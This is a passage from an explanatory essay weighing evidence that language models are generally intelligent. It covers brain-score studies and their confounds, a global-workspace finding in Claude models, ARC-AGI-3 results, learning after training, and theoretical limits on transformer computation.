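Representational similarity analysis compares the brain and the network without a regression. Researchers calculate how similar the brain's responses are for every pair of sentences, do the same for the network, and correlate the two sets of similarities. The 384 sentences make 73,536 pairs. The correlation is higher if, for example, the brain and the network each respond similarly to sentences about bread and cake but differently to one about a volcano. This method gives weight to all of a network's activity, whereas a regression can use the small part that predicts the brain's responses and ignore the rest. A network can therefore score well on an encoding model even if most of what it computes has no counterpart in the brain.

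### The founding studies

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf et al., 2021) tested how well 43 models predict brain activity in three datasets. The first combined the reading scans described above with a second experiment on six people. The second contained electrode recordings from five people reading single sentences, and the third contained scans of five people listening to stories. GPT2-XL did best, and on one dataset it accounted for 100% of the explainable variance. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language system may be optimised for predicting the next word, as GPT-2 is. Untrained networks also predicted brain activity surprisingly well, which led to speculation that the transformer design is itself somewhat brain-like.

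Two studies from 2022 supported the link with prediction. Goldstein and colleagues, in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, recorded from electrodes in nine epilepsy patients as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. The patients' brain activity carried information about the next word before it was spoken, as expected if the brain were predicting it. GPT-2's representations of words in context also predicted the activity better than representations that ignored context. Caucheteux and King, in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, studied 102 people who read 400 separate sentences. The similarity between networks and brains depended mainly on how well a network could predict words from their context. Both studies mostly reported correlations between predicted and recorded activity, and neither claimed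 to account for all the activity that could be explained.

### What simple features can explain

Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used, and found that earlier studies had shuffled the sentences before dividing them into training and test sets, so sentences from one passage could end up in both. Blood flow changes slowly, so scans taken a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is reading. A regression can use this resemblance to predict the test scans if its inputs indicate which sentences come from the same passage.

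To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues created features that contained no information about language, but gave each passage its own code and made neighbouring sentences within a passage look alike. With shuffled data, these features predicted the reading scans better than GPT2-XL, and accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other. On the story scans, their score was over 100 times GPT2-XL's. When the researchers held out whole stories, GPT2-XL did no better than chance on those scans. For the reading scans, holding out whole passages nearly reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers, so the results from shuffled data were also wrong about which layers were most brain-like.

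Feghhi and colleagues then used the stricter split to see how much of GPT2-XL's remaining score simple features could account for. They compared a regression on simple features with one that also included the network's activity. Suppose the network alone explains 4% of the variance, the simple features alone explain 5%, and the two together explain 6%. The network adds 1 percentage point to what the simple features explain, so the simple features account for the other 3 of its 4 points, or 75%. The table gives this share for the two reading experiments as the researchers added kinds of features one at a time.

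| Features in the regression | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| The same, plus word meanings without context | 81% | 90% |
| The same, plus the sense of each word in its sentence | 86% | 93% |
| The same, plus sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

For an untrained GPT2-XL, sentence length and position alone accounted for 98% and 100% of what the network explained. A random network contains both by accident, because each token adds a small positive amount to the sum, which makes the total larger for longer sentences, and the network's input marks every token's position. The success of untrained networks is therefore no evidence that transformers are built like brains. In the electrode recordings, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82% of what the trained network explained.

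Part of the match is real, though. Both brains and networks respond to what words mean, and word meanings produce the largest step in the table's first column. But GloVe, a 2014 method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, did almost as well. Combined with sentence length and position, its lists accounted for 82% and 87%. A table of word meanings doesn't have general intelligence, so a finding that such a table can mostly reproduce has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

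One reply is that, as *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) reported, training consistently raised the scores of three different types of network, so the scores reflect something that networks learn. That is compatible with the table, since networks learn word meanings, among other things. Feghhi and colleagues also acknowledge that their datasets were small. With many hours of recordings per person, the gap between simple features and a language model might be much larger.

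### Prediction without a shared mechanism

Even a high score that survives these controls wouldn't show that a network works the way a brain does. A quartz watch predicts the hands of a church clock almost perfectly, though the watch uses a vibrating crystal and the clock a pendulum. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers et al., 2022) makes this objection. An object's shape and texture go together in ordinary photographs, so a network that relies on texture can predict activity in a brain area that responds to shape. Experimenters can expose the difference by showing people and networks a cat with the skin of an elephant. People tend to see a cat, while many networks trained on photographs classify it as an elephant. Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers should run experiments like this, which change one factor at a time, instead of competing for the best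 prediction. They say that, by this standard, the networks explain almost none of what psychologists have learned about vision.

Golan and colleagues replied in 2023 that neural networks are a language for expressing hypotheses about the brain rather than a single hypothesis. If one network fails an experiment, researchers can build another with a different design or different training. This is a good defence of using networks in neuroscience, but it doesn't justify inferring a shared mechanism from a high brain score, and the argument for general intelligence depends on that inference.

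### Whether better models are more brain-like

If brain scores track intelligence, they should rise as models become more capable. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, found that larger models predicted brain activity better, with an improvement of about 15% between models with 125 million and 30 billion weights. But larger models also supply the regression with more numbers, which can improve its predictions even if the models are no more brain-like.

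AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Schrimpf, controlled for this in *From Language to Cognition*. They tested models of eight sizes at 34 points in training. Once they held the number of features constant, size no longer reliably predicted the brain score. The link between predicting words well and predicting the brain also faded in models that had surpassed human proficiency with language. Brain scores followed the models' grasp of linguistic rules more closely than their world knowledge or reasoning, which kept improving. Scores on stricter tests were still below the noise ceiling, so the earlier figure of 100% seems to be a result of lenient tests. The 2022 study of three network types had already found that a network's skill at predicting text was a poor guide to its brain score.

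If brain scores level off while reasoning continues to improve, the scores don't measure whatever makes newer models more capable. That would seriously weaken them as evidence of general intelligence.

Most of this research concerns language. In *Path to Intelligence*, Ngo, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for similarities between a language model and the brain in a simple reaction task. Patients with electrodes in their brains saw a target on a screen, waited half a second or one and a half seconds for it to change colour, and pressed a button. The researchers turned each trial into text, with one token for every 10 milliseconds, and gave examples to the model. After six examples, it predicted when people would press with a typical error of about 60 milliseconds. The researchers then trained a mapping from the model's activity to the patients' brain activity, and concluded that the two share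 a structure over time.

The evidence for this is weak. The prompt marks when the target appears and when it changes colour, and brain activity also changes at those moments, so a mapping could do well by using the timing in the prompt. Ngo and colleagues call the mapping linear, but part of it is a neural network with several layers, which can fit far more complicated relationships. They also compared the moments at which short and long trials looked most different in the model and in the brain. In the half-second before the early colour change, these moments were within 50 milliseconds of each other in 29% of samples. Two points placed at random in a window of that length would be that close 19% of the time. In the last window they examined, the figure was 7%, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

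### Language and thought in the brain

Even if better data and stricter controls showed a close match between language models and the brain areas that process language, its relevance to general intelligence would still be unclear. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that these areas do little else. They form a connected network in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left side, known as the language network. In brain scans, it responds reliably when people listen to, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically, understand computer code or work out what someone else is thinking. Demanding tasks of many kinds instead activate a separate group of frontal and parietal areas called the multiple-demand network.

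Brain damage provides stronger evidence than brain scans, which show that an area is active but not that a person needs it. People with global aphasia, usually after a stroke, can neither produce nor understand more than a few words. Some of them can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect and handle complicated social situations. These people remain generally intelligent after losing most of what their language network did. Feghhi and colleagues took their main results on the reading scans from voxels inside the language network, so the scores concern a part of the brain that much of human intelligence does not require.

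Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is using language to get things done in the world and also requires reasoning, knowledge and social understanding. They judged that the models of the time had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. Their assessment of functional competence is out of date, but the distinction still explains the result of AlKhamissi and colleagues. If the language network mainly handles formal competence, a model that has mastered grammar can improve its brain score only slightly, however much its reasoning improves.

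None of this counts against general intelligence in language models. The human brain handles language and reasoning in different regions, but a network could run both through the same layers. Mahowald and colleagues note that models pick up many non-linguistic abilities because people have written down so much of what they know. A low match with the brain's language network would be equally uninformative, since a system could think well while processing sentences in a way that no brain does.

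### A global workspace in language models

A network might also resemble the brain in how it is organised, even if its activity does not predict brain scans. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, describes a brain in which many specialised processes run side by side, mostly outside awareness. According to the theory, when information enters a shared workspace, all of these processes can use it, and the person can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

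In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported something similar in the company's Claude models. They compared the models with the theory and not with brain recordings. They began by looking for internal states that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in the internal activity would affect the activity at the top of the network, from which the model's words come:

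$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here h is the list of numbers for one token at a given layer. The effect runs from the token at position t to the same position or a later one, t′. E is the average over all such pairs in 1,000 texts. Averaging separates what a model generally tends to output from effects that depend on one text. The researchers used J to derive a direction in the network's activity for every token in its vocabulary. They call the states that combine a few of these directions the J-space. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the models' activity.

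Gurnee and colleagues had selected these states only because the model could report them, but the states also turned out to be important for reasoning. Given the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 internally represented "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Such replacements produced the expected new answer in 70% of 50 two-step questions on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

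A control makes the result more convincing. The researchers used a different method to build representations of the unspoken middle step, then split each into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part usually made up 10 to 15% of the representation, but replacing it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Replacing the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading into the J-space.

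The J-space also seems to matter only for some kinds of task. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was processing a Spanish passage, it said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Removing the most active J-space directions reduced accuracy on two-step questions to close to zero, but barely affected sentiment judgments or answers to multiple-choice questions. The model coped better with school mathematics problems when it wrote out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

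Two further findings fit the theory. The human workspace holds very little at once, and when Claude read a list of unrelated words, its J-space held only about six of them at any time, with one or two at any single layer. The theory also predicts ignition, a sudden switch in which one interpretation of an unclear stimulus takes over. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model mixtures of two country names in varying proportions, activity in the early layers changed smoothly with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the layers, it jumped to one country or the other.

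### What the workspace finding supports

Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space has many of the functions of the brain's workspace, but only some of its architecture. They found no clearly separate specialised processors, and information in the model moves up through the layers in a single pass, while the brain's workspace depends on loops. They don't claim that Claude has experiences. Their method finds only concepts that have a single token in the vocabulary, and they don't know whether the J-space is empty in the early layers or the method fails there.

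In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, call the finding a landmark. They also list differences: ignition in Claude still needs a fuller demonstration, the brain probably has dedicated cells for its workspace, and Claude has almost no activity of its own when nothing prompts it. Anthropic invited this commentary, and Dehaene used Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft, so it isn't a fully independent assessment. But Dehaene and Naccache proposed tests that the finding could have failed. In one, which Anthropic adapted from experiments on conditioning in animals, the first word of a sequence determines the last. Removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words came in between, but not when the two were adjacent. The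 result is preliminary, but it is what Dehaene and Naccache would expect from studies of people and animals. Anthropic's collection *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also includes a replication by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who reproduced some of the findings on a model with public weights.

This is better evidence than a brain score, mainly because the researchers intervened on the network and its answers changed as predicted. Its relevance to general intelligence doesn't depend on the comparison with brains. Unfamiliar problems often require using a known fact in a new role, so an internal state that many processes can use is valuable for solving them. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by replacing one concept with another inside the model and asking it different questions. Swapping France for China, for instance, changed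 the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 types of question, though, such swaps produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. The swaps worked well for countries and poorly for numbers. The researchers can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or their method misses how it represents them.

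The questions were also short and mostly about familiar facts, so the experiments show how Claude combines what it knows but not how far that ability extends. So far, having a workspace does not distinguish strong models from weak ones, since Haiku 4.5 and a base model both show signs of one. If most large language models turn out to have a workspace, failing to find one in a particular model would be more informative than finding one, given how badly Claude reasoned without its workspace.

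## Learning after training has ended

When an unfamiliar problem requires facts or skills that a system lacks, the system has to learn them, not just combine facts it already knows. Some theorists give this ability to learn more weight than any score, because developers can increase a system's skill by adding training data.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, believes this has happened to its own first two tests. In both, the test-taker sees a few examples of a small coloured grid before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to another grid. Every puzzle is different, so memorised answers are useless. But the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a way round this. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles of the same type, check the solutions automatically, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of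 times. The foundation found a hint of such exposure in Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received grids of numbers with no mention of ARC, yet in its reasoning it used green for 3 and magenta for 6, which is ARC's colour code. This suggests that its training data contained a lot of ARC material, though not that Google put it there on purpose.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. His full formula averages over many tasks and many possible courses of training. For one task and one course of training, it comes down to:

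$$\theta \times \frac{GD}{P + E}$$

- θ is the level of skill that the system reaches.
- GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the test's solution that the best solution to the training situations doesn't already supply. It lies between 0 and 1.
- P, the priors, is the share of the solution that the system had before it started learning.
- E, the experience, is the relevant information it received while learning, measured against the length of the solution. Information counts again if the system failed to absorb it the first time, so E can exceed 1.

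Suppose two systems learn to play a new card game equally well, with θ at 0.9. The difficulty is 0.6 and both start with priors of 0.1. The first system learns from a few hands, so its E is 0.2 and it scores 0.9 × 0.6/0.3 = 1.8. The second needs thousands of hands, so its E is 1.1 and it scores 0.9 × 0.6/1.2 = 0.45. They would score the same on a test of how well they play, but by Chollet's measure the first is four times as intelligent at this task.

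If the solution from training also works in the test, generalization difficulty (GD) is 0 and the system gets no credit, however well it performs. This prevents a system from scoring well through skill that comes only from more training data or built-in knowledge. But Chollet measures solutions by the length of the shortest program, as Legg and Hutter do with environments, so nobody can calculate either score exactly. The ARC tests are a practical substitute, using puzzles that need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, in the hope that people and machines start with similar prior knowledge.

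### Where a model can keep what it learns

A language model can learn after training in several ways, which differ in what changes and how long the change lasts.

| Kind of learning | What changes | How long it lasts | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The text in the context, and so the model's internal activity | Until the session ends or the text no longer fits | Everything after the session, and some detail earlier if software shortens the text |
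| External memory | Files or a database outside the model | Until someone deletes them | Whatever the model doesn't write down or fails to look up |
| Test-time training | A temporary copy of the weights | Usually one task | The copy, which the software discards |
| Online learning | The weights themselves | Until later training overwrites them | Often some of what the model knew before |

In-context learning doesn't require weight changes because training has already taught the network to use the information in its context. If a prompt says that "florp" means three and "zib" means five, a good model can work out that florp plus zib is eight, but it won't retain those definitions in the next session. External memory can carry the definitions over, but it can carry over a skill only if the model can put that skill into words.

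*Real AGI*, a 2024 forum post, likens the context window to human working memory, stored texts to memories of particular events, and weight updates to the gradual learning of facts and habits. It adds a fourth type of human learning, learning from reward, and judges that agents built on language models had "one and a fraction" of the four at the time. The post includes continuous learning in its definition of AGI, arguing that a system needs it to think about topics outside its training data.

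### Catastrophic forgetting

Online learning is difficult because a network uses the same weights for many skills. For example, a model with two weights might output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Training on a first task has set both weights to 1, so the input (1, 1) gives the correct answer, 2. A second task requires the answer 3 for the input (1, 0). Training on the second task alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, because w₂ doesn't affect the output for that input. The model now gets the second task right, but its answer to the first has become 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, but nothing in the second task's data would lead training to them.

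In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported that a small network that had learned sums involving 1 lost the ability to do them while learning sums involving 2. Researchers now call this effect catastrophic forgetting. Developers can prevent much of it by mixing old training data with the new, but every update then takes a lot of computation.

Another remedy is to change very few weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a network with a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots that a new fact activated unusually strongly. They measured forgetting with Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Ordinary training on new facts cut the network's score on those questions by 89%, and a common method that trains only a small add-on cut it by 71%. The sparse method cut it by 11%, and the network learned the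 new facts just as well.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model write its own training material. The model read a passage and wrote out implications, and the researchers trained it on what it wrote. They rewarded it for material that improved its later answers. The model then answered 47.0% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But when the researchers made such updates one after another, the model gradually got worse at questions about earlier passages.

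Test-time training avoids the problem by discarding the changed weights after use. In the ARC Prize contests, entrants train a copy of a model on variations of a puzzle's few examples before it answers. The method reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2024, and the 2025 winners used it to get 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. They had also trained on many synthetic puzzles beforehand, so their score reflects both skill from that earlier training and new learning during the test. In the news report *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) gives the 2026 winning score on ARC-AGI-2 as 91.25% and credits the year's progress partly to adaptation during the test.

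These are mostly small models on narrow tasks. No frontier model in commercial use is publicly known to update its weights as people use it. Developers do train later versions on past conversations, and a few specialised products come closer to online learning. The company behind the code editor Cursor reported in 2025 that it retrained its autocomplete model several times a day, using data on which suggestions users accepted. A company that updated a large general model this way would have to store separate weights for each user or risk mixing users' private information, and it couldn't fully test a model that kept changing.

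### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system learns during use, regardless of where it stores what it learns. Each environment is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing happens between moves. The player gets no instructions and has to discover how the game works and what counts as winning. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games. They also required that random play beat a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except for some easy opening levels.

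To set a human standard, the foundation had 486 members of the public play 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the environments therefore applies to people collectively, not to each person.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the player took. If a is the system's number of actions and h is the human baseline, the median among the people who completed the level, the score is:

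$$S = \left(\min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)\right)^2$$

If people need 10 actions to finish a level, a system that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a system can't make up for unfinished levels by finishing others in especially few actions. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. The formula roughly measures E, the experience in Chollet's definition, but only the experience a system gains inside the game.

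When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark was released in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% under the rules in the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37% under the original rules, which compared models with the second-best of ten players. Six months after the release, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the harness that preserves its reasoning, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the Provider Adapter.

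| Model | 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores in the last three rows come from Faisal and are less certain than the rest. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the higher scores without naming a harness. Its figure for Fable 5.2 is in the last column because it is well above the standard score Faisal gives.

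Many other models still score near zero on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.8%. Working out a rule from provided examples is evidently much easier for these models than finding out what to try.

### Where Astra's learning takes place

Astra has the same weights on both harnesses, and they don't change during a game. Anything it learns about a game must therefore be in the text and reasoning that the harness passes from one move to the next. On the standard harness, Astra has to write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter preserves its hidden reasoning and, when a game runs long, condenses the earlier part of the conversation instead of cutting it off. The 37-point difference comes from how much of this material each harness keeps.

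Astra's public notes record the positions of objects, the effect of each control and the order of planned moves in an algebraic shorthand that it invented for the game. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote programs for a maze with guards, including one that modelled the guards' patrols and another that checked its predictions against what happened. These are explicit world models that anyone can read.

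ARC Prize also tested Astra with different amounts of reasoning before each move. On the Provider Adapter, the amount hardly affected the score, and Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to none. On the standard harness, it scored lower with low effort (17.5%) than with none (35.2%), possibly because a model without hidden reasoning writes its reasoning in its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps. On games that Astra solved on both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, presumably because it didn't have to repeat earlier reasoning.

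A harness can also supply the solution itself. In early trials with a harness that Duke University researchers had built around a few public games, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. It scored 0% on both without the harness. The researchers had put their own understanding of certain games into the software, and it didn't carry over to others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that a provider offers to all its customers but not harnesses designed for the test. OpenAI had just reported 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with two such settings, against 7.8% on the official harness. Those figures imply a nearly fivefold gain, but OpenAI's headline, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), describes a threefold one, so the two scores may not come from the same set of games.

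The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because human players didn't have to forget their reasoning after every move. But ARC Prize expects a future AGI to succeed on the standard harness too.

### Why a perfect score isn't proof

On the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says this surprised it, because it had expected models to need many more actions than people even once they could finish the games. But ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, unlike most problems in the world. Its next test, planned for early 2027, is meant to measure the invention of new ideas, according to Faisal.

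From the start, the foundation has defined AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. That definition is broader than this test, which is a reply to critics who could complain that the foundation moves the goal each time a model reaches it. Success at one family of games is evidence that a system meets the definition, and strong evidence if the games were really new to the system.

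It is hard to establish whether the games were new to the models. The foundation keeps the scored games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones. But newer models appeared after the format became public, so their developers could have trained them on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a possible sign of such training in Opus 5. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this is consistent with training on that type of game, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used, and it is not evidence about Astra.

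People also depend somewhat on familiar material when they reason. *ARC-AGI-3* claims that human reasoning isn't bound by domain knowledge, but psychologists have found otherwise. In a 1982 experiment by Richard Griggs and James Cox, 29 of 40 students correctly chose which cards to turn over to check a rule about the drinking age, but none did so for a rule about letters and numbers with the same logical form.

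Counts of actions also do not show how people and models choose their moves. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) provides recordings of people thinking aloud as they explore the ARC-AGI-3 games. Researchers can compare these recordings with the models' written reasoning. If Astra forms and drops hypotheses much as a first-time player does, training on similar games becomes a less likely explanation for its speed.

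### The slow chess master

Chen and colleagues answer the objection about inefficient learning by comparing two chess masters, in a passage quoted by a commenter at Daily Nous. One took ten years to reach mastery and the other took one, but they are equally good players. This shows that slow learning doesn't reduce the skill someone already has, but not that slow learners are just as able to deal with something new. If both masters took up a new game, the faster learner would probably be ahead for years, and general intelligence includes competence on unfamiliar problems.

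The commenter Elisa Freschi thinks the difference in data is too large to compare children with language models. A child hears about 100 million words by the early teens, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 150,000 times as many. Freschi concludes that babies recognise patterns, while language models learn only through the volume of data. Another commenter, Joshua Harris, calls the disparity strong evidence that children and models learn in fundamentally different ways.

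The objection that models learn inefficiently is probably right, but it concerns how they learn during training. ARC-AGI-3 measures what a trained model can learn afterwards, and by that measure Astra is quicker than most people. A very inefficient training process can evidently produce an efficient learner, at least for small games. Chen and colleagues' reply would be stronger if it cited results like this instead of the chess master example.

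Chollet's formula still counts the training data. If the system is the trained model, what it learned from those trillions of tokens is part of its priors. If the system is the untrained network, the same material is experience. Priors and experience are both in the denominator, so Astra could match people move for move and still score far below them on his measure. There is no reason to adjust for training when assessing what Astra can do, but there is when predicting how it will cope in a field with little written material.

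Astra mastered the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 with fixed weights, which counts against the argument in *Real AGI* that a system must learn continuously to think about new topics. Human amnesia also counts against it. David Duffy, also at Daily Nous, likens language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who can't reliably form new memories, and doesn't think such deficits rule out general intelligence. The best-known amnesic patient, Henry Molaison, lost the ability to form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, but his IQ score didn't fall. A language model has built up its abilities in training, which is a reply to the possible objection that Molaison had built up his over years of normal learning.

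Still, Molaison could not have learned a new profession, and many ordinary tasks depend on knowledge that accumulates for months. A model that takes in 50,000 tokens a day at work would fill a context of 1.05 million tokens in three weeks and then depend on summaries and files. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 at zero for storing new long-term memories. ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether newer systems do better, because its games are short and learning one helps little with the next. A more direct test would give a system and a new employee the same unfamiliar job for several months and compare how much each improves. If the system kept up by using its files, it would hardly matter that its weights had stayed the same, but if it stopped improving after a few weeks, then however quickly it learns a game, it would lack a large part of what people can do.

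## Recurrent computation

A model that relies on its own files is working in a loop, because it reads back what it wrote earlier. A transformer's fixed stack of layers contains no such loop, because a higher layer's output for a token never returns to a lower layer. In the mammalian cortex, by contrast, almost every area that receives connections from another area sends some back, according to *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition*. If intelligence needs this kind of recurrence, a transformer seems to lack something essential.

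### What a single pass can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer answering in one pass can perfectly solve only problems in the class TC0. This class contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve when their size and depth are restricted. A circuit is a network of simple gates without loops, and a threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and checks the count against a fixed number. The circuit's depth, which is the longest path from input to output, must stay the same however long the input is. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length n (as n² or n³ does, for example, but not as 2ⁿ does).

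Merrill and Sabharwal's proof assumes that for an input of n tokens, each number inside the transformer has at most a constant times log n bits. For a million tokens, log n is about 20. Earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation assumed unlimited precision, which would let a single number store the whole input. Real models are even more restricted than the proof assumes, because their numbers don't gain bits as the input grows.

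The limit comes from the parallelism that made transformers successful. They process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits modern hardware, but a parallel computation can't contain a long chain of dependent steps. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any equally parallel design would have a similar limit.

### Tracking five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone repeatedly swaps the cups in two of the five places. Swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 turns ABCDE into BCADE. The same swaps in the opposite order give CABDE, so counting the swaps of each kind is not enough to determine the final order of the cups. A light switch is easier to track because its final position depends only on whether the number of flips was odd or even, which a shallow circuit can work out.

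The obvious way to track the cups takes one step per swap. A faster, parallel method combines 1,000 swaps in neighbouring pairs to get 500 rearrangements, combines those to get 250, and reaches a single rearrangement after 10 rounds. A million swaps take 20 rounds. Because the number of rounds keeps growing with the number of swaps, a network that used this method with a fixed number of layers would run out of layers if the sequence were long enough.

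*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) explains why researchers doubt that a cleverer method could avoid this. In 1989 David Barrington proved that tracking five objects through any number of rearrangements is as hard as any problem in a class called NC1, which circuits can solve if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If a TC0 circuit could track the cups, TC0 circuits could solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. Most specialists believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. So although one-pass transformers certainly stay within TC0 (given the precision assumption), it is only a conjecture that they cannot track the cups. The conjecture would not apply to four cups, because rearrangements of four objects break down into simpler operations that shallow circuits can handle.

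Many useful tasks contain the same problem as the cups. Merrill and colleagues give the examples of running a computer program, following who has what in a story, and tracking a chess game from a list of each move's starting and ending squares.

However, the theorem explains very few of the mistakes models make in practice. A network that could do one round of pairing every few layers would need well under a hundred layers to track a million swaps, and a million swaps wouldn't fit in Astra's context. Real models fail on much shorter sequences. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, tested a 27-billion-parameter model on sequences of rearrangements of five items. Without visible reasoning, it answered only 3 of 100 correctly when there were two rearrangements, and it usually copied the last one as its answer. A limit that applies to very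 long inputs can't explain this. The model had presumably not learned to combine the steps internally, although a network of its size could.

### Writing out the steps

When the same model wrote out intermediate steps, it answered 96 of the 100 correctly, and it made no mistakes on sequences of 8, 16 or 32 rearrangements. Each arrangement it writes down becomes part of its input, so to get the next one it only has to apply one more change to the last. The work per step stays the same however long the sequence is. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem doesn't cover this kind of written reasoning, called chain of thought, because the model uses its own earlier output. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) notes that with written steps, one or two layers are enough for the five-cup problem.

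How much a transformer gains from writing out steps depends on how many it writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is small. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can track the cups. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), a polynomial number of steps lets a transformer solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are roughly those ordinary computers can solve in a reasonable time. These results show what a transformer with the right weights could do, but not that training will find those weights.

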